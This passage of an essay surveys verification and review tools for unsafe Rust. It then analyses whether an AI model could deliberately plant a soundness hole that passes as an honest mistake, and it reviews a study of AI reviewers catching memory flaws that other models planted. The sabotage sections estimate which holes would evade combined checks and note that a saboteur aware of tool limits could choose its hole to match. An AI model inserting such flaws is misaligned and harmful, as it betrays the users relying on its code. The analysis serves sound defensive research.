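RustBelt's proofs need experts to guide a proof assistant through the argument. Other tools work on Rust code itself and leave more of the reasoning to automatic solvers. Consider this unsafe function, which sets the first `n` bytes of a buffer to zero:

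```rust
/// # Safety
/// `n` must not be greater than `buf.len()`.
pub unsafe fn zero_first(buf: &mut [u8], n: usize) {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        unsafe { *buf.get_unchecked_mut(i) = 0 };
        i += 1;
    }
}
```

#### Bounded model checking

Kani, a tool from Amazon Web Services, needs a harness much like a fuzzer's:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(9)]
fn check_zero_first() {
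    let mut buf: [u8; 8] = kani::any();
    let n: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(n <= 8);
    unsafe { zero_first(&mut buf, n) };
}
```

Here `kani::any()` stands for all possible values. Kani translates the program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some choice of values leads to an error, then passes the formula to a solver. If the programmer had written `i <= n` in the loop, the solver would find the case where `n` is 8 and the function writes to a ninth byte.

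The formula can't contain an endless loop, so Kani copies the loop body a fixed number of times. The second line of the harness sets this number. Cook and colleagues explain that Kani also checks whether the loop could run longer and reports a failure if it could. With this check on, setting the number too low doesn't lead to a false proof.

A less obvious limit is that the harness only tries eight-byte buffers. If a colleague adds a faster method for 16 bytes or more, and it writes past the end of the buffer when `n` isn't a multiple of 16, the harness will still pass.

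Contradictory assumptions can also make a proof meaningless. If the harness assumed both `n <= 8` and `n > 8`, no value would satisfy both, and Kani would find no errors in the call, however faulty the function was. Kani's `cover` macro lets a programmer check that some execution reaches the code.

#### Deductive verification

In deductive verification, the programmer states why the code is correct and a tool checks the argument. Verus is one such tool for Rust. For `zero_first`, the programmer would write the safety contract as a formal condition, `n <= buf.len()`, and add a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is `i <= n`, and the argument goes as follows:

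1. At the start, `i` is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. The loop body runs only if `i < n`. Since `n` is at most the buffer's length, the write is within bounds.
3. The body then adds one to `i`, which is still at most `n`.

This covers buffers of every length, but somebody has to find the invariant, which is much harder for code with many pointers. Kani can also use loop invariants instead of its fixed bound.

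VeriFast uses separation logic, which describes ownership of memory. Cook and colleagues report a VeriFast proof for the standard library's `LinkedList`. The proof describes a list as a chain of nodes, each in a separate piece of memory, so no node can appear twice and the chain can't form a circle. A caller adding a node at the front must own both the list and the new node, and the function must return a correct list that is one node longer.

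The proof covers 19 functions directly, and the soundness of five others follows from it. VeriFast needed small changes to the source, so another step proves that the changed code can do everything the original can. The proof assumes that the list uses the program's global allocator. According to the paper's overview, VeriFast rules out all undefined behaviour, including aliasing violations, but according to its detailed account, the tool doesn't check the aliasing rules for mutable references or boxes.

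#### What a successful proof may leave out

Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) describes a proof that a small crate for computing greatest common divisors always finishes and never panics. The post leaves proving the answers correct for later, so a function that always returned 1 would satisfy the same specification. Wrong answers may not matter for memory safety, but if a specification omits a safety condition, code that violates that condition can also satisfy it.

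Some safety conditions are hard to write down. A contract usually describes the state before and after a call, but Rust forbids even creating certain invalid references. If a function creates one halfway through, the undefined behaviour has already happened by the time a tool checks the result. Cook and colleagues ran into this difficulty, as did Le Blanc and Lam (2025) in *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)*.

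A proof may also rest on unproved statements. In Verus, a programmer can mark a function as `external_body`, and the tool accepts the function's contract without examining its code. This is useful for calls to C or the operating system, but one wrong contract can invalidate every proof that relies on it.

The tools can have bugs too. Cook and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified Kani, VeriFast or the solvers behind them. In one experiment, Claude spent about 19 hours fuzzing a compression library written in the proof language Lean. The most serious bug it found was a buffer overflow in Lean's run-time system.

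### The campaign to verify the standard library

Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation began a public contest in November 2024 to prove that Rust's standard library is free of undefined behaviour. The organisers divide the work into challenges with cash rewards, and automatic checks rerun the proofs for each proposed change. *Verify Rust Standard Library Effort*, the contest's handbook, lists the lack of a specification first among the difficulties.

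The library has about 34,000 functions. About 7,500 are unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe but contain unsafe code. In the first 15 months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, and growth had levelled off by October 2025. The Kani team then built Autoharness, which generates a harness for every function it can handle and calls the function with all possible arguments. It produced 16,748 harnesses, of which 11,970 passed.

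| Functions | Approximate total | Passed with Autoharness | Of these, with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7,500 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe, containing unsafe code | 3,000 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | 23,500 | 10,194 | 67 |

Most of the passes are therefore for functions with no unsafe code of their own. These results are still somewhat useful because Kani also checks any unsafe code those functions call. But Autoharness verified only about 11% of the unsafe functions and 32% of the safe ones that contain unsafe code. Contributors wrote 675 of the manual harnesses for unsafe functions. Even if each covered a different function and passed, Kani would have verified only about a fifth of the unsafe functions.

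Cook and colleagues consider proofs against a contract the strongest, and count 989 functions with such a proof. That figure may be too high, because it includes all 694 manual harnesses with contracts, while the paper's graph shows only 492 functions with handwritten contracts in `core` and `std`, 450 of them verified. The remaining harnesses could be for functions in `alloc`, the library's third part, or some functions could have several harnesses and be counted more than once.

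#### Which errors the proofs cover

The Kani proofs cover out-of-bounds accesses, null and dangling pointers, uses of uninitialised memory, and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code. They don't cover data races, violations of the aliasing rules or misuse of inline assembly.

Kani also doesn't check that a function leaves its data in a valid state. A method that only overwrites a vector's length does nothing forbidden while it runs, so it can pass even if the new length makes a later read go out of bounds. RustBelt's approach would reject it. This is one reason to be cautious about the 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract. They may be harmless, or they may be dangerous in a way Kani doesn't check. The Rust Foundation calls such results "a useful triage signal, not yet a complete safety proof".

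A failed harness is just as hard to interpret. Rust's `Duration`, for example, stores a number of nanoseconds that must be below one billion. Autoharness may try larger numbers, which no correct program would produce, and report an error. The campaign labels such failures "needs contract". This avoids false alarms, but a real bug could remain among the labelled failures until somebody writes the contract. The researchers have tried using language models to turn `SAFETY` comments into contracts, but people still have to review the results.

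Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions. More than half, 9,635, were generic, and Kani would need a separate harness for each type they work with. Nobody has yet solved the two challenges on concurrency, which concern `Arc` and the atomic types it depends on.

These gaps help explain why the campaign found none of the memory-safety bugs that Microsoft reported soon afterwards. Bugs that involve panicking clean-up code or incorrect trait implementations arise mainly in generic functions, which Autoharness skips. The campaign did find wrong `SAFETY` comments and missing `unsafe` markers. It also found two bugs in the library's processor-specific functions, by randomly testing 565 of them rather than by proof.

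### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about Rust source code still relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided relying on the compiler by proving properties of the compiled machine code. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries.

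The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each has one or more entry points, functions that accept arbitrary bytes from a fuzzer and pass them to the library. The proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

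If an entry point passed any key to the earlier function `pick`, a proof for that entry point would have to cover the one key that breaks `pick`. The proof attempt would fail and expose the bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. The errors included a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

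The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but Rocq checks each step, so nobody has to. People do need to check the specification and the model of the computer.

#### Limits of the guarantee

The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in PCs and servers than x86. An x86 build of the same library contains different machine code and would need its own proof. The proofs also depend on a model of Linux and do not cover threads, dynamically linked libraries or hardware faults.

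A proof about machine code also doesn't show that the source is free of undefined behaviour. A program that uses the earlier method `record_view` might do what its author intended when built with one compiler version. A proof about that build would be correct even if the next compiler version broke the program.

Like any fuzzing harness, each entry point calls the library in a particular way, so the proofs also don't rule out errors that need a different sequence of calls, such as the use-after-free in `ssh2`.

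Anthropic's work also included an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language. Claude used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. A proof can't replace this kind of testing, because it doesn't show that the formal description matches the Python people use.

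#### Other processors and stronger properties

Other groups have since applied similar methods to more common processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), the security company Zellic presents a proof covering a complete x86 Linux program, including the C library built into it.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond memory safety by verifying the encryption protocol in `libsignal`, the Rust library behind the messaging app Signal. The verification covers machine code for the ARM processors that most phones use. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and the processor model. A person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and Lean checks the other agents' proofs against the approved specifications.

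Proofs have become much easier to produce, so errors in the specification now matter more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with these tasks, but the results above support the argument. In `libsignal`, a mistake in 26,000 lines, about 0.4% of the size of the proof, could make the other 6.5 million lines prove the wrong thing.

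### Counting unsafe code

Most teams can't prove all their dependencies correct, so they must choose which ones to read. The tool cargo-geiger lists every crate a program depends on and counts the unsafe functions, expressions, traits, implementations and methods in each. It counts the code that the current build uses separately from the rest of the crate, and shows which crates declare `forbid(unsafe_code)`.

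These counts help a reviewer choose where to start, but they don't measure danger. `SmallVec` contains one unsafe expression both before and after a colleague adds `grow`, but only the version with `grow` is unsound. A carefully tested crate for processor instructions might contain thousands of unsafe expressions and no bugs. The counts also miss unsafe code that macros generate and C code that a crate calls.

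Cargo Scan, which Hassnain and Stanford used in their search for dangerous library functions, flags both unsafe code and operations that could have harmful effects, such as opening files, running commands and using the network. It also shows which functions lead to them. A reviewer decides whether each flagged operation is safe, unsafe or safe only if the caller takes certain precautions. In the last case, the tool directs the reviewer to the callers.

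Cargo Scan would therefore flag the code that writes to `/proc/self/mem`, while cargo-geiger would count no unsafe code in it. Neither tool is designed to detect a compiler bug. The function `extend` from issue 25860 has no unsafe code and opens no files, so neither tool would distinguish it from any other safe function.

### Recording who has reviewed a crate

Mozilla's cargo-vet records the judgements of people who have read a crate's code, in files that a team keeps with its project. Each entry lists the reviewer, the crate version and the standard that version meets. When a dependency changes, cargo-vet reports an error until the team has an audit for the new version. The reviewer can review just the differences from a version that already has an audit. Teams can also import audits from organisations they trust, such as Google.

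The tool has two built-in standards. `safe-to-run` means that a developer can run the crate on their own computer without expecting harm. `safe-to-deploy` means that the crate shouldn't introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. For `safe-to-deploy`, reviewers must understand all the unsafe code and any use of powerful features such as file access, but they don't have to check all the crate's logic.

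This judgement concerns reasonable use and does not certify that the crate is sound. Reviewers can accept a crate with an unsound function if no sensible program would call that function in a dangerous way. Teams can define their own stricter standards. Google's audits, for example, include a scale for the risk of undefined behaviour, which separates crates without unsafe code from those with varying degrees of unsoundness.

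A project can pass the check without anybody having read all its code. When a team starts using cargo-vet, the tool lists the existing dependencies without audits as exemptions, so the first check succeeds immediately. The team is supposed to replace these exemptions with audits over time. Anyone who wants to know how much of a project people have reviewed has to count the exemptions.

A team can also trust every release from a particular publisher, which saves work but means that nobody on the team reads new versions. Cargo-vet would have flagged the malicious `arrayref` release and its new dependency `proc-macro1` unless the team had trusted the account that published them. Either way, a developer who compiled the project before running the check would have started the malware.

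The tool cargo-crev relies on individual reviewers instead of organisations. They publish reviews with a digital signature and a fingerprint of the exact source code, so nobody can attach a review to different code without detection. In each review, they give a rating and state how thoroughly they read the code and how well they understood it. Users choose which reviewers to trust, and can extend that trust to the people those reviewers trust.

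The signature proves who wrote a review, but not that the reviewer was right. A reviewer who read only the unsafe block in `SmallVec` could honestly sign a positive review of the version with `grow`.

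## Could a model hide a soundness hole?

Researchers have mostly tested the tools and review methods described so far on accidental mistakes. A model that wrote Rust code and wanted to leave a way into the finished program could choose its mistake. The argument that it could get away with this has four premises:

1. Models write a lot of Rust that needs unsafe code or calls to other languages.
2. A hole left on purpose can look like an honest mistake.
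3. Some holes get past the available checks.
4. Reviewers can't cheaply take the opportunity away.

These premises concern opportunity only. Whether any model would want to sabotage its users' code is a separate question.

### How much unsafe Rust models write

By October 2026, Meta's engineers had written twice as much in-house Rust that year as in the previous nine years combined, according to a statement quoted in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026). The post partly credits AI agents, because they make it easy to try a new language.

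AI has also made rewrites cheap. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes two recent Rust versions of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. The developers of one put its cost at $8,600. Stenberg adds that curl is an unusually easy case, since models have trained on its code for years and can check their work against thousands of existing tests.

A rewritten library often needs unsafe code because C programs will still call it. One example is giflib, a C library for GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents its rewrite as a model for replacing other C and C++ dependencies. 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that two Google engineers gave the library's roughly 3,000 lines of C to the Gemini model and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the original symbol names so that existing C code could use the new version.

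Gemini's first version made mistakes with pointer ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust exchanged data with C, and the engineers had to correct them. Gemini then repaired the code in repeated rounds while an automatic test compared it with the original C code. The Rust and C versions produced identical images for more than 30 million real GIF files. A fuzzer ran for six days and 200 million iterations and exposed two faults in the old C code, one of them an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. When outside researchers later reported that out-of-bounds write as CVE-2026-26740, Google's production systems were already using the Rust version.

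何 gives no figure for the unsafe code that remained. Some must remain, because the library has to follow raw pointers that C programs pass to it. The engineers therefore found Gemini's mistakes in the part of the library where Rust's compiler helps least. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. The image comparison is good evidence that the library decodes ordinary files correctly, but it doesn't show that every permitted sequence of calls is free of undefined behaviour.

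The rewrite of Bun, whose AI-generated audit came up earlier, is much larger. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation from Zig, a language with manual memory management. A poster in the FreeBSD forum discussion *AI and Rust triggers* quotes a text search that found 10,428 unsafe blocks in 736 files. The poster puts the Rust code at about 732,000 lines, or about one unsafe block for every 70 lines. This count is informal, but the audit's total of about 13,300 uses of unsafe code is similar. Bun has since released the rewrite as stable version 1.4 (Willison, 2026).

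Systems built for translation can produce code with few unsafe lines. In *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026), unsafe lines made up less than 3% of the code for every model on two test sets, and 3.39% for one model on a harder set. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) used the compiler to count unsafe constructs because the models' own estimates could be wrong. In some programs, the number of certain unsafe constructs grew after the model revised its code.

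Most Rust needs no unsafe code. A model writing an ordinary web service has no good reason to use the unsafe keyword, and a reviewer would notice if it did. The premise therefore applies only to certain kinds of work, such as rewrites of C libraries, drivers and language runtimes. Even at 3% unsafe code, a translation of 100,000 lines would contain 3,000 unsafe lines, and one faulty line can be enough to corrupt the program's memory.

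### Telling sabotage from error

Experts make serious mistakes in unsafe Rust. Microsoft found bugs in the standard library, and Google's Android team has described a bug in unsafe Rust that almost became the team's first memory-safety vulnerability in the language.

Models also make mistakes when translating C to Rust. In *RustAssure*, Bai and Palit (2025) had language models translate five C programs and libraries. The Rust compiled for 89.8% of the functions, and 72% of those, or about 65% of all the functions, returned values equivalent to the original's when a tool compared them for symbolic inputs. The remaining functions don't necessarily all contain bugs, but Bai and Palit warn that models often introduce subtle errors that unit tests and fuzzing can miss. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) lists "misleading code" and code that discards type guarantees among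 its categories of fault.

A missing bounds check in such a translation is far more likely to be an honest mistake than to be deliberate. But a reviewer can reject a hole without knowing why it exists, and Miri reports the same error whoever wrote the code. Looking like an honest mistake therefore does little to keep a hole from being found. It matters more afterwards, because a team that assumes the hole was an accident will repair it and keep trusting the model with similar work.

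A record of many repaired holes could reveal a pattern, such as a model making more mistakes in code exposed to attackers than in equally difficult code elsewhere. A team would need a lot of data to see this, and a model that planted only one hole would leave no pattern.

Some kinds of hole look more suspicious than others. Programmers often leave out a check by mistake when writing a binding to a C library, but hardly anyone has an honest reason to write the function behind cve-rs or to open `/proc/self/mem` for writing. The premise is therefore much stronger for faulty unsafe code than for holes that exploit compiler bugs or go through the operating system.

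### What might pass two checks

Suppose a team runs a static analyser on its code and then asks a language model to review it. In the tests described earlier, UnsafeChecker missed 17 of 53 bugs, and Claude Mythos 5 missed 10 of 21 when it had only the source code. The following calculation is an illustration. It treats those results as each check's chance of missing a hole and assumes that the two checks' misses are independent:

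17/53 × 10/21 ≈ 0.32 × 0.48 ≈ 0.15

Of 100 holes, about 32 would get past the analyser and about 15 past both checks.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because some holes are harder than others for any reviewer. Suppose half the holes are easy and half are hard. The analyser misses 10% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones, while the model misses 20% and 76%. Their overall miss rates are still 32% and 48%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 2% of the easy holes and 41% of the hard ones pass both checks, or about 22% of all holes instead of 15%. The overall miss rates alone are consistent with any share from 0%, if the model catches everything the analyser misses, to 32%, if it catches none of it.

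The two miss rates also come from different kinds of bug. Yin and colleagues tested their tool on memory errors in Rust, while the other test used logic bugs, mostly in C libraries. Nobody has tested both checks on the same set of soundness holes.

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Share that passes both checks |
|---|---|
| As above | 15% |
| The newer model Claude Mythos 5.2, which missed 6 of 21 | 9% |
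| Claude Mythos 5 knows which rule the code should follow, and misses 1 of 21 | 1.5% |
| The hole is of a kind the analyser doesn't look for | 48% |

The last row points to a more basic problem. Detection rates for accidental bugs can overstate how often the same tools would catch a planted hole, because whoever plants it may know the tools and their published limits, and could choose a hole they would miss.

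Planted holes may instead be easier to find than the known bugs in a benchmark. Those bugs all got past someone's earlier checks, so they may be harder to find than average. A planted hole also has to be useful to an attacker, so some input or sequence of calls must reach it. A reviewer may be able to find that input or sequence and demonstrate the error.

According to Faisal, the models in Anthropic's test found 316 bugs besides the 21 they were supposed to find. Of those, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A team that received such a list might reasonably think the review had worked well, even if it had missed a planted hole.

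Teams also have to filter what reviewers report. In an AI-assisted audit of Rust projects published by Openwall (2026), the auditors discarded or downgraded any finding that lacked a working demonstration before reporting to maintainers. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also filter out a report of a real hole that the auditors could not trigger.

### Tests with planted flaws

In 2024, a contributor who had done honest work for years put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of compression tools, and it reached pre-release versions of major Linux distributions. An engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins and errors from Valgrind.

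*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers catch flaws that other AI models plant, using 14 C and C++ libraries. An attacking model had to add a memory error to a real maintenance task and supply an input that triggered it. The attack counted as valid only if the input crashed the altered code but not the original. A reviewing model then examined the change without seeing the input and could edit the code. The attack survived if the program still crashed when the researchers ran the input again.

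Six attacking models produced 1,088 valid attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The results depended strongly on the attacker's task:

| Attacker's task | Valid attacks | Survived Sonnet 5 | Survived Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change, from a description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
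| One change, with the project's real fix available | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A history of 50 to 199 real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

Multiplying the three survival rates within each row, which assumes that the reviewers miss attacks independently, predicts that about four attacks would get past all three. In fact, 28 did. A second reviewer still helps, since one from a different company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed.

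Reviewing less code also helped Sonnet 5 catch attacks. Of the same 143 attacks, it caught 80% when given the full history and 90% when given only the altered changes and those that depended on them. This suggests that reviewers should divide long histories into smaller parts, although in practice they wouldn't know in advance which changes to select.

The Claude reviewers usually approved the attacks they missed. GPT-6-Sol left the code unchanged in only 21 of its 100 misses. In the other 79, it edited the wrong part of the code, usually after rejecting the change. A project that refused every change GPT-6-Sol rejected would therefore have stopped most of the attacks it missed, but would also have refused any honest changes it wrongly rejected.

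The attacking models were told they were in a benchmark and instructed to plant a flaw, so the study measures their ability to do so, not their inclination. Sonnet 5 refused in 22% of its attempts, Opus 4.8 in 15%, and the other attackers in fewer than 5%. Yang and colleagues caution that models may deliberately perform below their ability and that the refusal rates apply only to the instructions used.

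The study does not concern soundness in Rust, and no comparable published test appears to. The RustGo paper planted memory bugs in Rust programs to compare how quickly fuzzers reached them, not to test whether a reviewer would notice them.

Rust might raise or lower these catch rates. A Rust reviewer can start with the unsafe blocks and the modules around them, whereas in C almost any line could cause a memory error. But *CyberDual* counted only errors that crashed a program on a particular input, and a soundness hole may not crash any current program. The test also did not include human reviewers or proofs.

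Evidence from a different field suggests combining methods. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google uses to find vulnerabilities in V8, its JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This way of comparing them tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. By either measure, each system could find many bugs that the other could not. Neither figure measures how many bugs would survive because both systems missed them.

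Some holes therefore get past good checks, but their number is unknown. For Rust, the 15% in the illustration could be several times too high or too low.

### Taking the opportunity away

A team doesn't have to find every hole if it can stop a model from creating them or limit the damage they cause. Four measures could help, though some are much more burdensome than others.

#### Confining unsafe code to a small core

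A project can ban unsafe code everywhere except in a few crates that people review closely. This has almost no downside for most applications, because their own code needs no unsafe operations. Reviewers can also focus on those few crates. Under the ban, a model that writes ordinary application code can't add a faulty unsafe block without visibly changing the project's settings or adding a dependency.

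The measure takes much more work for a program like Bun. Even after all the replacements proposed in its audit, about 4,000 uses of unsafe code would remain, and reviewers would have to read both those and the safe code around them.

Every project also relies on the standard library, which is too large and changes too often for a quick review. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 verified systems in which even the largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines and took specialist teams several person-years. Verification has since come to take much less work because AI can write the proofs, so a reviewed core may not need as much effort as assumed, although people still have to check the specifications.

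#### Rejecting odd type-level code

A reviewer can reject complicated lifetimes, unused nested references and unusual trait objects unless the author explains why the code needs them. This adds little work in application code, where a clearer version is usually easy to write, and it would block a program that uses the best-known compiler hole.

But ordinary-looking code can also trigger a compiler bug. The five-line program that Claude found in August 2026 uses none of these features. A rule based on appearance would also have to cover moves inside index expressions, and nobody knew to add that until the bug became public. Library authors also have good reasons to write complicated generic code, so a strict rule would hinder them more.

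#### Updating the compiler

Updating Rust takes little effort and removes every hole that its developers have fixed, but unfixed ones remain, such as the one behind cve-rs. A team can partly compensate by running its tests in Miri, which may catch memory errors that these holes cause.

#### Sandboxing

A sandbox can limit the damage from an undiscovered hole in unsafe code, a foreign library or the compiler. It is therefore the strongest of the four measures against a deliberate hole, provided the sandbox itself is sound and the program inside cannot access anything valuable.

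The giflib project shows why teams may give up sandboxing. After the rewrite, Google removed the operating-system sandboxes that had isolated image decoding because it trusted Rust's memory safety. Removing them reduced the longest delays. That may be a sensible trade for a small library that people have corrected and tested heavily, but any remaining soundness hole could do more damage than it could behind a sandbox. If teams routinely make this trade for AI-written code, they will rely more on the checks whose miss rates are least certain.

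Reviewers may also examine Rust code less closely. Google's Android team reports that Rust changes spend 25% less time in code review than its other changes and that developers have to withdraw them about a quarter as often. These are benefits when code is written in good faith, but they would be a poor reason to relax the review of unsafe code from an author who might be dishonest.

For most application code, these measures together remove much of the opportunity to hide a soundness hole and take only modest effort, so the premise that reviewers can't do this easily is false there. The premise is largely true for drivers, language runtimes and bindings to C, which have to contain unsafe code and often can't run in a sandbox without losing speed.

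### Why not plant a logic flaw?

A saboteur may not need to break memory safety. The compiler will accept safe Rust code that checks the wrong password, skips a permission test or sends data to the wrong place.

Ordinary mistakes show how much damage such flaws can do. In April 2026, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, a Rust version of the basic Unix command-line tools. None was a memory error, according to corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, and neither the borrow checker nor Rust's standard code-checking tools had caught them. In simplified form, the worst looked like this:

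```rust
chroot(new_root)?;
let user = get_user_by_name(name)?;
setgid(user.gid())?;
setuid(user.uid())?;
```

The first line makes the program treat another directory as the root of the file system. The second looks up a user, which can load library code from that directory. The program gives up its administrator rights only in the last two lines, so someone who can put a file in the directory can run code as the administrator. Looking up the user before the first line fixes the bug. Rust's rules allow every operation here, so neither Miri nor a soundness proof would catch it.

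A more recent flaw, in the Rust library zip-rs, received a severity score of 10 out of 10. OpenNET's *Уязвимости в Rust-библиотеках zip-rs и librsvg* (2026) explains that a virus scanner could see one list of files in an archive while a program unpacking it got different files. The library has about 10 million downloads a week.

Logic flaws may also be harder to detect, because tools such as Miri have no general rule to check them against. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos 5 found only about half the logic bugs when given just the source code, while the reviewers in *CyberDual* caught at least 85% of planted memory errors. The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different models and the *CyberDual* reviewers examined particular changes after being told to look for memory errors. Still, it gives no reason to think that memory errors would be easier for a saboteur to hide than logic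 flaws.

This objection is strong where the code already handles passwords, permissions or money, because a logic flaw there can give an attacker what they want directly, and a soundness hole would add little. It is weaker for a GIF decoder. A logic flaw in safe decoding code can usually do no worse than produce a wrong picture or crash the program, because the code doesn't need to touch anything else. A soundness hole in the same decoder could let a malicious image read or change any data in the program that uses it, including passwords the decoder was never given.

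Reviewers who trust Rust code because it compiles may miss logic flaws, and may also miss soundness holes if they take compilation as proof of memory safety. In a post, nikomatsakis quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who called Rust a perfect language for agents because code that compiles is approximately correct. nikomatsakis sees some truth in this but adds that type systems can't show "the presence of correctness".
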